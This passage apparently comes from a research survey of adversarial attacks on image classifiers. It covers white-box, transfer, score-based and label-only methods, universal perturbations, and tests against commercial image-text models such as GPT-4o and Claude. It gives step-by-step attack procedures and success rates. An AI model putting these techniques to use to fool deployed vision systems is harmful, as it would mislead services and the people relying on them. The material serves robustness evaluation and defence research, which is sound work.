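On a CIFAR-10 network with 11.5% test error, DeepFool changed images by an average of 2.3% of their L2 norm, compared with 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and FGSM took 0.18. Szegedy and colleagues' method averaged 2.4% but took over 50 seconds. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the average changes were 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison favors DeepFool because FGSM is designed for L-infinity budgets, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. DeepFool's changes are still tiny, though, and they are upper bounds on the smallest changes that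 would have fooled the network.

DeepFool commits to the nearest approximate boundary at each step and has no guarantee of finding the true minimum. It also cannot aim for a chosen label, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes. Carlini and Wagner went back to the slower penalty method and changed its loss. Their L2 attack solves, in its basic form,

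minimise (L2 size of r)² + c × max(0, max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t)

where z_i is the network's score for class i before softmax. The second term measures how far the target class t trails the leading class. Once t is in front, that term is zero and the optimiser works only on shrinking the change.

Using the difference between two class scores as the loss, instead of cross-entropy, keeps the gradient from being rounded to zero when the network is very confident. The gradient of cross-entropy weights each class by its probability. If the correct class leads every other by 110 points, the other probabilities are too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to store, and the computed gradient is zero for every pixel. FGSM and PGD then cannot determine how to change the image, although the network may be as vulnerable as any other.

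Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first one. Carlini and Wagner (2016) show in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that this makes the scores very large, which hindered earlier attacks. Those attacks had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks and 0.5% on distilled ones. The new attacks found a targeted adversarial example for every image on both kinds of network.

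### AutoAttack

By 2020, better attacks had broken many published defences, and researchers who tested their own defence with PGD could easily choose settings that overstated its robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed these unreliable results partly to PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy loss. They built AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning.

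The core of AutoAttack is Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with a step size of 2ε so that it can search the whole perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. Its only free parameter is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes.

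Croce and Hein also replaced the Carlini-Wagner difference with a ratio. That difference changes if someone multiplies all the scores by a constant, which does not alter a single prediction, and extreme rescaling could still cause numerical trouble. For a correctly classified image, their loss is

−(highest score − second score) / (highest score − third score)

Scores of 9, 6 and 3 give −0.5. Multiplying them all by ten leaves this value unchanged but changes the Carlini-Wagner difference from −3 to −30.

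AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps, aiming for any wrong label.
- APGD with the ratio loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein that looks for the smallest change, again for 100 steps towards each of nine labels.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

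An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining the attacks matters because each one performs poorly on some networks. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while APGD with the ratio loss reduced it to 0%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defended networks. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had claimed, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. For the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the original researchers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps. AutoAttack was an obvious candidate for a common standard because it was automatic, took little compute and was nearly always harsher than the researchers' own tests. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that RobustBench, a public leaderboard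 of hardened networks, adopted it.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, and their caution is justified. Talluri mentions a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended networks.

### Aiming for a chosen label

An attacker who wants any wrong label moves uphill on the loss for the correct label y. One who wants a particular label t moves downhill on the loss for t, so the FGSM formula becomes

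r = −ε × sign(∇_x loss(f_w(x), t))

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target class t. A picture of a cat is probably easier to turn into a dog than into a truck. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for random, easiest and hardest targets. On ImageNet they approximate the easiest and hardest by trying 100 random labels, since trying all 999 would take too long. Success rates can also have different denominators. Dong and colleagues divide untargeted successes by the number of images the network classified correctly, and targeted successes by the total number of test images.

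Targeted attacks are also useful to an attacker who doesn't care which wrong label the classifier gives. Croce and Hein compared untargeted APGD, restarted five times, with nine targeted runs, each towards a different label. Both used the ratio loss. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 comparisons, by up to 12.5 points. Part of the advantage may come from making nine attempts instead of five. Targeting also saves computation in FAB. The untargeted form needs a gradient for every class at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes.

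### What undefended networks lose

The table shows accuracy for networks with no defence at all. The budgets are L-infinity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network and data | Source | Clean accuracy | Attack and budget | Steps | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | Mądry and colleagues | 99.2% | FGSM, 0.3 | 1 | 6.4% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | Dong and colleagues | 92.6% | FGSM, 8/255 | 1 | 21.6% |
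| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | Dong and colleagues | 92.6% | BIM, 8/255 | Several | 0.0% |

Dong and colleagues attacked a ResNet-56, which belongs to a widely used family of convolutional networks. A single gradient step lowered its accuracy by 71 percentage points, and the basic iterative method (BIM) and DeepFool each lowered it to 0.0%. The permitted change was far larger than necessary. For the median test image, BIM needed an L-infinity change of 0.002, about half of one brightness level. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so a change of one level, the smallest that can be saved, would have been enough for many of the images.

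ImageNet networks are just as fragile. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a budget of 1/255. Dong and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 78.0% for Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images. DeepFool's average change of 0.19% on GoogLeNet was also measured on ImageNet. DeepFool perturbs each image until its label changes, so accuracy under attack is zero or close to it by design.

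These networks are mostly convolutional designs from before 2020. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, have since become a common alternative, but they are also vulnerable. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports a vision transformer with 97.28% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. One step of FGSM at 8/255 cut that to 22.58%, nearly the same as for the older ResNet-56. Raising the budget eightfold, to 64/255, cut accuracy only to 12.67%, which fits the view that a single large step overshoots. The paper also reports results for PGD with ε limiting the sum of all the pixel changes. At 8/255, accuracy stayed at 97.28%, because a total of 8/255 spread over a whole image allows almost no change.

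*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) compares convolutional networks and transformers whose clean accuracies are typical of ImageNet models:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.28% | 15.45% | 0.01% | 6.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.10% | 52.46% | 9.67% | 3.82% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 80.00% | 46.78% | 5.12% | 5.85% |
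| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 78.83% | 48.21% | 6.30% | 6.87% |

The table does not show that PGD is stronger than AutoAttack, because the attacks changed the images by different amounts. The signal-to-noise ratios reported for ResNet-18 correspond to a root-mean-square change of roughly 48 levels out of 255 for FGSM, 3 for PGD and 1 for AutoAttack. Comparing models under the same attack is safer. The two transformers kept slightly less accuracy than ResNet-50 under PGD and slightly more under AutoAttack, so neither design has a clear advantage. Compressing the images as JPEG files before the attack made the models less accurate under attack. PGD then left ResNet-50 with 0.98% accuracy and ViT-B/16 with 0.57%, although compression alone had reduced their accuracy by only 14 and 9 points.

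CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. To use it as a classifier, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. Developers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no training on those classes. *ATAC* (2025) describes how PGD applies without modification. The similarities to the captions serve as class scores, and the attacker computes their gradient with respect to the pixels through the image encoder. A white-box attacker needs the captions as well as the weights, since the captions define the classes.

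*ATAC* calls CLIP highly vulnerable, and the budgets in this literature suggest the same. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains and tests at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, and its tests include 100-step PGD, a Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack. These budgets are smaller than the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10, but they apply to larger images. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 1/255 gives an L2 change of 1.52, close to the 1.74 that 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) compares versions of CLIP on 13 image datasets. Versions hardened against attack kept much more accuracy under attack than the others, but lost some clean accuracy.

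### Why such small changes work

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, in which thousands of tiny changes to the input add up. Designers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

The success of FGSM is good evidence for the linear explanation, because the method would fail if the loss were not roughly linear near the image. Plain linear classifiers are also vulnerable, which non-linearity cannot explain. The linear explanation also predicts that the direction of a perturbation should matter far more than its size, and another experiment is consistent with this. A maxout network trained on images with random noise of ±ε added to each pixel still had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM, hardly better than the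 89.4% of the network trained without noise.

Linearity holds only up to a point, however. If the loss were linear over the whole budget, many small steps would achieve no more than one large one, yet on ResNet-56 the single-step FGSM left 21.6% accuracy and the iterative BIM left none. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial changes that pointed against the gradient at the original image. A more basic gap is that the linear account explains how small shifts add up but not why training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns people can't see.

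Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that predict the class well in clean images but do not survive small changes (summarised in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, 2026). Suppose that photographs of cats contain a faint checkerboard pattern 2 levels strong, and photographs of dogs contain the same pattern with light and dark swapped. Averaged over thousands of pixels, the pattern would identify the animal reliably, so training would reward a network for using it. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels could reverse the pattern in any photograph without a visible trace. On this view, the network has correctly learned a cue that predicts the class, but it is vulnerable because that cue is easy to overwrite. This explanation is compatible with local linearity, which describes how the attacker finds and adds up such cues.

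If fragile patterns cause the vulnerability, a network trained on adversarial examples should stop using them. The 2026 paper tested this on artificial data, where the researchers knew in advance which patterns were fragile, and the network dropped exactly those patterns. The same check is much harder on a real classifier because the fragile patterns in natural photographs are not known in advance.

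Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, investigate whether superposition causes adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. For example, three features in a two-dimensional space could lie at angles of 120 degrees, and increasing one by 1 would then reduce the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can exploit this interference by changing features that seem irrelevant to disturb the one that decides the label. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that training for robustness changed superposition. In ResNet-18, they showed only that robustness training affects superposition.

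The direction of cause in real networks therefore remains open. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* offers a different reading of the ResNet-18 result, in which robustness training removes fragile features and superposition falls because fewer features remain to be stored. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) favours superposition as an explanation but accepts that no single explanation covers all adversarial examples. In its account, linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and superposition determines which directions are sensitive.

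## Evasion without access to the model's weights

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights cannot differentiate its loss, so the gradient attacks described above do not work directly. The alternatives depend on what the attacked model returns. If the attacker gets no answers from it, they can craft an image on their own network that may also fool the attacked model. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can measure how small changes to the image affect them. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search for the point at which the label changes.

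### Crafting the image on another network

A transfer attack creates an adversarial image without querying the victim model. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, runs a white-box attack such as BIM on it, and submits the resulting image to the victim. However, an iterative attack can overfit to the surrogate by exploiting quirks that the victim does not share. Attackers commonly use three methods to reduce this overfitting.

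Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients instead of following only the latest one:

g ← μ × g + ∇_x loss / ‖∇_x loss‖₁

x ← x + α × sign(g), clipped to the budget

If μ is 1 and the scaled gradients for one pixel value over three steps are 5, 4 and −2, BIM moves the value up, up and down. The running totals are 5, 9 and 7, so the momentum method moves it up each time, despite a reversal in the third gradient that may be peculiar to the surrogate.

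With input variation, the attacker resizes and pads the image at random before each gradient computation. The change then has to work on many slightly different versions of the image, so it depends less on the details of any one. The attacker can also use an ensemble of surrogate models and maximise the average loss over them, because a change that fools four different designs is more likely to fool a fifth than one that fools only a single design.

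In the 2020 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, momentum and input variation made attacks transfer better on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. An undefended ResNet-56 kept 70.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under transferred BIM at 8/255, 71.5% with momentum and 73.3% with input variation. Dong and colleagues suspect that BIM overfits more on ImageNet because its images have many more values to adjust.

The success of transfer attacks depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* that almost all transfer attacks fooled undefended ImageNet networks nearly 100% of the time when the budget was large enough. At 8/255, half the usual budget for these tests, success against Inception v3 could fall below 60%. Both figures are for attackers who accept any wrong label.

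The success of a targeted transfer attack also depends on how many steps it runs. Papers usually stop after a fixed number, often 40. When Suya and colleagues ran a method that combines momentum with input variation for longer against DenseNet-201, its targeted success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. The attacker has no good way to tell when to stop. The attack fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but its success on the victim kept rising long afterwards. Against a hardened Inception v3, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogates kept increasing.

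### Why a borrowed gradient works

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much an attacker loses by using a surrogate. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the pixels, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker moves the image a distance ε in the direction of ĝ. If the victim's loss is roughly linear near the image, it rises by

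ε × ‖g‖₂ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker uses g itself, so the cosine is 1. If a surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.25 with the victim's, the attacker needs four times the budget to raise the loss by the same amount.

The formula contains two of the three factors that the researchers identified. The size of g is a property of the victim, and a victim with small gradients is harder to attack from any surrogate. The cosine measures how well the surrogate matches the victim. The third factor is how much retraining the surrogate on a different sample of similar data changes its loss. If the loss changes a lot, the attack has probably reached a local maximum of the loss that exists only in that surrogate.

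Demontis and colleagues tested transfer attacks on several types of classifier trained to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Each victim learned from 5,900 MNIST images and each surrogate from 5,900 different ones, with no queries to the victim. For each learning algorithm, they compared a strongly regularised version, in which training penalises complexity, with a weakly regularised one. The strongly regularised versions were harder to attack and, on average, made better surrogates, because their loss functions were smoother and more stable. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did almost as much damage. The cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and victim's gradients also predicted how close a transfer attack came to the white-box result, but a real attacker cannot compute it without the victim's gradient.

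Even random forests, which have no gradient, were easy to fool this way. They classify an image by a vote among decision trees, which compare pixel values with thresholds. One tree separated the digits by checking whether one pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

The same derivation covers indiscriminate poisoning, with g and ĝ now the gradients of the loss on clean validation images with respect to the poisoned image. The training set in this experiment had 500 clean digits and up to 125 poisoned ones, so at most 20% of it was poisoned.

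Poisoning generally worked best when the surrogate was regularised about as strongly as the victim, whereas evasion usually worked better with a strongly regularised surrogate, whatever the victim. In some pairings, poison crafted on a surrogate did more damage than poison optimised against the victim itself, probably because the search found a better solution on a smoother surrogate. Random forests were fairly resistant to poisoning, and so were neural networks when the poison came from simple linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these models have enough capacity to fit a few poisoned digits without changing how they classify the rest.

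These were small two-class problems, and the researchers did not craft poison on neural networks because the nested optimisation was too hard. The formula for evasion should apply to large networks wherever their loss is close to linear, but the advice on choosing surrogates has less support for large networks.

### Estimating the gradient from confidence scores

If the victim returns its confidence in each class, the attacker can compute the loss for any image they submit. They can then estimate the gradient one pixel value at a time, by submitting two copies of the image that differ only in that value:

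∂loss/∂x_i ≈ [loss(x + h e_i) − loss(x − h e_i)] / 2h

Here h is a small number and e_i is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. ZOO, an early attack of this kind, uses such estimates in the Carlini-Wagner method. The estimates are accurate, but one complete gradient takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

NES and SPSA save queries by changing all the pixel values at once in random directions. For n random vectors u_1 to u_n, the NES estimate is

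ĝ = (1/n) × Σ [loss(x + h u_j) − loss(x − h u_j)] / 2h × u_j

The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises along u_j, so steeper directions get more weight in the average. With 50 directions, the attacker uses 100 queries to estimate a CIFAR-10 gradient instead of 6,144. The estimate is crude, with a cosine of only about 0.13 to the true gradient, but the attacker can take many more steps with the same number of queries, and the errors partly cancel out.

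Dong and colleagues allowed score-based attacks up to 20,000 queries per image. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, NES and SPSA each reduced the accuracy of the undefended ResNet-56 from 92.6% to 0.0%. They were less effective against a network trained on adversarial examples, which kept 65.5% accuracy under NES and 61.1% under SPSA. NAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 48.6%. It learns a probability distribution of altered images from which a random draw is likely to fool the classifier, whereas NES and SPSA estimate a gradient.

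### Random search with squares

Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, is simpler still. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the L-infinity version as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by the full budget ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose at random whether to raise or lower the whole square by ε relative to the original image.
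3. Submit the result. Keep the new square if it narrows the gap between the correct class and the highest wrong class, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

On a 224 × 224 image, the squares shrink from 50 pixels a side to 3 over a run of 10,000 queries. The attack keeps the change to almost every pixel at the maximum allowed throughout, so it never uses queries to test smaller changes.

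The shape matters because convolutional networks scan an image with small square filters, and a uniform square completely covers the filter's area at more positions than scattered pixels or a long rectangle of the same area. On ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with the same number of pixels changed at random positions.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on three undefended ImageNet networks, using 1,000 validation images, an L-infinity budget of 0.05 (nearly 13 levels out of 255) and a limit of 10,000 queries. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the reported query counts cover only successful attacks.

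| Victim | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16-BN | 100.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 means that the random stripes alone fooled VGG-16-BN on at least half of the images. Ordinary random noise is far less effective, as the linear example in the previous section showed, but this budget is also large.

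Average query counts can mislead because they leave out failures. Against Inception v3 with an L2 budget of 5, SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100. But SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included hard images on which SimBA-DCT had failed. On the images where every tested attack succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647.

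Square Attack sometimes does better than attacks that use the weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it with an L2 budget of 2.5 on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity changes. White-box PGD left 36.0% accuracy even with 100 restarts, because the network's gradients were a poor guide, while one run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries left 2.4%. At the L-infinity budget of 0.3 used in training, Square Attack left 88.25%, close to the 88.13% of the best white-box attack at the time. Square Attack needed 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each for this result, or up to a million queries per image, which is reasonable for a researcher testing their own network but not for someone attacking an online service.

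### When the victim returns only a label

An attacker who sees only labels usually learns nothing from a small change to an image, because the label rarely changes. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced Boundary Attack, which avoids this problem by starting with an image that the victim already labels differently from the original, such as random noise or a picture of another class. The attacker then moves this image towards the original. At each step, they try a random change that brings it a little closer and keep the change only if the label still differs from the original's. The image moves along the boundary of the original's class until it looks almost like the original.

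In the original experiments, the attack's final changes were about as small as those from gradient-based attacks. However, it needs a very large number of queries, many of which make no progress because the proposed change is rejected.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put the rejected proposals to use. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Find the boundary by binary search on the line between the misclassified image and the original. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length.
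2. Submit B copies of the boundary image, each with a small change δ in a random direction u_b, and compute (1/B) × Σ φ_b u_b. Here φ_b is 1 if the copy gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the right one.
3. Move in the resulting direction, away from the correct class, and shorten the step if the label turns out to be correct again. Then return to step 1.

The sum in step 2 estimates the direction of the gradient, because directions that lead to a wrong label count positively and the others negatively. The estimate works only near the boundary, since anywhere else all the copies get the same label and the sum is random noise. Chen and colleagues proved that at the boundary the estimate points, on average, in the direction of the gradient as δ shrinks to zero.

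*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump did better than Boundary Attack on defended MNIST networks when both used the same number of queries. Both attacks look for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it, so their success rates are meaningful only with a stated limit on the size of the change.

Attacks succeed much less often when the attacker can't see the model's scores. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only method for targeted attacks succeeded in 20% of attempts within 10,000 queries, whereas attackers who saw every score almost always succeeded.

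Many commercial services fall between these two cases and return scores for only the most likely classes. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for this setting. They adapted Square Attack to use only the top score, and their version clearly outperformed the published attack but mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. The best attack for these services may therefore be much stronger than any that researchers have tested.

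Query limits protect a service only if they are strict. In 2019 Google's Cloud Vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, according to Chen and colleagues, so an attack needing 10,000 queries would have taken under six minutes. A provider could also watch for long series of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely send.

### The price of lost knowledge

Dong and colleagues ran all these kinds of attack on the same CIFAR-10 networks, so their results show how much weaker attacks become as the attacker loses access. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any attack of each kind produced at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, counting any wrong label as a success.

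| Network | Clean | White-box | Scores, up to 20,000 queries | Transfer, no queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, undefended | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| PGD-AT, trained on adversarial examples | 87.3% | 48.3% | 48.6% | 70.0% |
| TRADES, also hardened in training | 84.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 80.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 58.9% |
| ADP, several networks voting | 94.1% | 12.2% | 2.4% | 70.4% |
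| RSE, random noise inside the network | 86.1% | 23.5% | 48.6% | 59.8% |

Hiding the weights barely protected most of these networks when the attacker could see scores and send enough queries. In three rows, the score-based attack even beat the white-box attacks. An attacker with the weights can also use the scores, so the white-box attacks tested, which did not include AutoAttack, were weaker than they could have been in those rows.

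RSE is the exception: NES barely reduced its accuracy, leaving it at 79.7%. RSE adds random noise at every prediction, so the same image can get different scores on consecutive queries, and an attacker comparing two queries cannot separate the effect of their change to the image from the noise. An attacker with the weights can average the gradient over the noise, which is why RSE did much worse in the white-box test.

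Attackers without access to either the scores or the weights had to change images far more. The median change needed to fool ResNet-56 rose from half a brightness level with white-box BIM or NAttack to about 12 levels with transferred BIM. The choice of surrogate may explain part of that gap. The researchers crafted the transferred images on TRADES, except for those aimed at TRADES, which they crafted on PGD-AT. They chose these hardened surrogates because attacks crafted on the other networks rarely fooled TRADES or PGD-AT. An undefended surrogate might well have worked better against the undefended ResNet-56.

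The table leaves out label-only attacks because the two that Dong and colleagues ran, Boundary Attack and an evolutionary method, use L2 budgets. Against them, the defences ranked much as they had under score-based attacks, and RSE again resisted well.

Later benchmarks have covered many more attacks. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implemented 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks and ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Djilani (2024) objects in *RobustBlack* that most such comparisons use weak defences. Of the 13 black-box attacks tested there, even the most advanced had limited success against networks with simple adversarial training. Networks hardened against AutoAttack also resisted black-box attacks better. Transfer worked best when surrogate and victim were similarly robust, which supports the doubt about using TRADES to attack ResNet-56.

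Some defences offered little protection even against attackers without white-box access. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences on each of two datasets against black-box attackers who adapted to them, and seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25%.

### Knowledge that black-box studies take for granted

Suya and colleagues argue that transfer attacks that send no queries often give the attacker a great deal of knowledge through the surrogate model, even though they seem to assume an attacker who knows very little. They reviewed 164 attacks and sorted them by the queries allowed, how detailed the answers are, and the amount and quality of the attacker's data, where quality means how far its images and labels overlap with the victim's.

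In the most studied transfer setting, the surrogate and victim models are trained on the same dataset. For example, a researcher downloads a surrogate trained on ImageNet and uses it to attack a victim also trained on ImageNet. The attacker never handles the training data but benefits from it because the surrogate has learned from it. An attacker lacks this advantage when the victim is trained on a company's private data. Earlier work found that attacks succeed much less often when the training sets don't overlap.

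The criticism applies to the evidence above. Dong and colleagues state that their transfer attacks assume access to training data, and Demontis and colleagues trained their surrogates on different images from the same collection as the victim's. Their results therefore apply to an attacker who can collect data very similar to the victim's. That is plausible for photographs of common animals but much less so for data such as a hospital's scans. Suya and colleagues found no study of an attacker who has plenty of data that overlaps only partly or not at all with the victim's. They consider this perhaps the most realistic case.

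Unequal knowledge also distorts comparisons between attacks. ODS-RGF, a query attack that uses surrogates to choose its search directions, had appeared to beat Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates by first trying a transfer attack on each image, then running Square Attack only on the images where the transfer failed.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
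|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

Surrogates thus reduced the average number of queries by a factor of 20. Square Attack's 2,317 queries are many times the 31 to 197 reported for ImageNet in the paper that introduced it, so query counts from one set-up are a poor guide to those in another.

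An attacker without suitable data could try to copy the victim model by training a surrogate on its outputs. This can take far more queries than attacking a single image. One method that needs no data of its own used at least 4 million queries to copy CIFAR-10 models, although the attacker would make these queries only once and could reuse the copy.

### Commercial image-text models

Large commercial image-text models are a harder test of whether attacks transfer, because their weights and training data are private. These models describe pictures or answer questions about them instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so attack success rates against them cannot be converted into accuracy drops for a classifier.

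*ADVEDM* (2025) attacked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 with 100 photographs at an L-infinity budget of 16/255. It used four public image-text encoders as surrogates, including three versions of CLIP. The success rates of its two methods were about 20% and 30% lower than in its gray-box tests. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found commercial models harder to fool than open ones, so it combined input variation with an ensemble of surrogates to attack GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4.

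Some newer models resist these attacks better, though they are not necessarily immune. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both photographs and their captions using ALBEF, an open image-text model, as the surrogate, then prompted smaller commercial models to classify each pair as matching or not. An earlier attack called SGA succeeded on about 69% of pairs with GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, but on 33% with GPT-5 nano and 47% with GPT-5 mini. Because the attack also changed the text, these rates overstate what an attacker could do by altering the image alone.

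Some claimed success rates are much higher. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) cites a paper whose title gives a rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When models answer in free text, the success rate depends heavily on how closely an answer must match the attacker's target to count as a success.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested its images on newer models through their ordinary browser interfaces. In one example, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants. A few examples are not enough to estimate how often this happens, but they show that an image made without any access to these models can fool all three.

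## Universal perturbations, patches and physical objects

An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign needs a single change that works on many images, because they do not know in advance what photographs a passing car will take and so cannot compute a new gradient for each one. A change of a few brightness levels may be lost in printing and photography, but the attacker may not mind using one that people can see.

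### One change for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint change v that an attacker could add to almost any photograph. The usual budget still limits its size, but the attacker can no longer tailor it to each image. It has to meet two conditions:

size of v ≤ ξ

f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of all images x

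The search starts with the perturbation v at zero and goes through a set of sample images. If adding v doesn't change an image's label, DeepFool finds the smallest further change that would. The algorithm adds this change to v and projects the result back into the budget. It repeats this over the sample until v changes enough of the labels.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet training images to compute perturbations with an L-infinity limit of 10 levels out of 255. On the 50,000 validation images, these perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the predicted labels, depending on which of six convolutional networks they targeted. This fooling ratio is not an accuracy drop, because it includes images that the network already misclassified. For ResNet-152 the ratio was 84.0%, so accuracy under attack could be at most 16%, plus the share of images that the perturbation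 happened to correct.

A universal perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new images. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks, although the lowest rate for any pairing of networks was 39.2%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that classifiers assigned most of the altered images to a few dominant classes. They suspect that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would explain why a single perturbation causes classifiers to mislabel so many different photographs.

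### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, replaced the norm budget with limits on three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δa and a vertical shift δb. A pixel at position (a, b), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

a′ = a cos θ − b sin θ + δa

b′ = a sin θ + b cos θ + δb

The angle could be up to 30 degrees either way and each shift up to about 10% of the image's width or height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Norms are a poor measure of how much such changes alter what a person sees. Moving a picture of black and white stripes sideways by one stripe inverts every pixel, yet a person would see the same stripes.

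The researchers compared a gradient search over the three numbers, the worst of ten random choices, and a grid search over 775 combinations. The table shows the accuracy that ordinarily trained networks kept.

| Data and network | Unaltered | One random change | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
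| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

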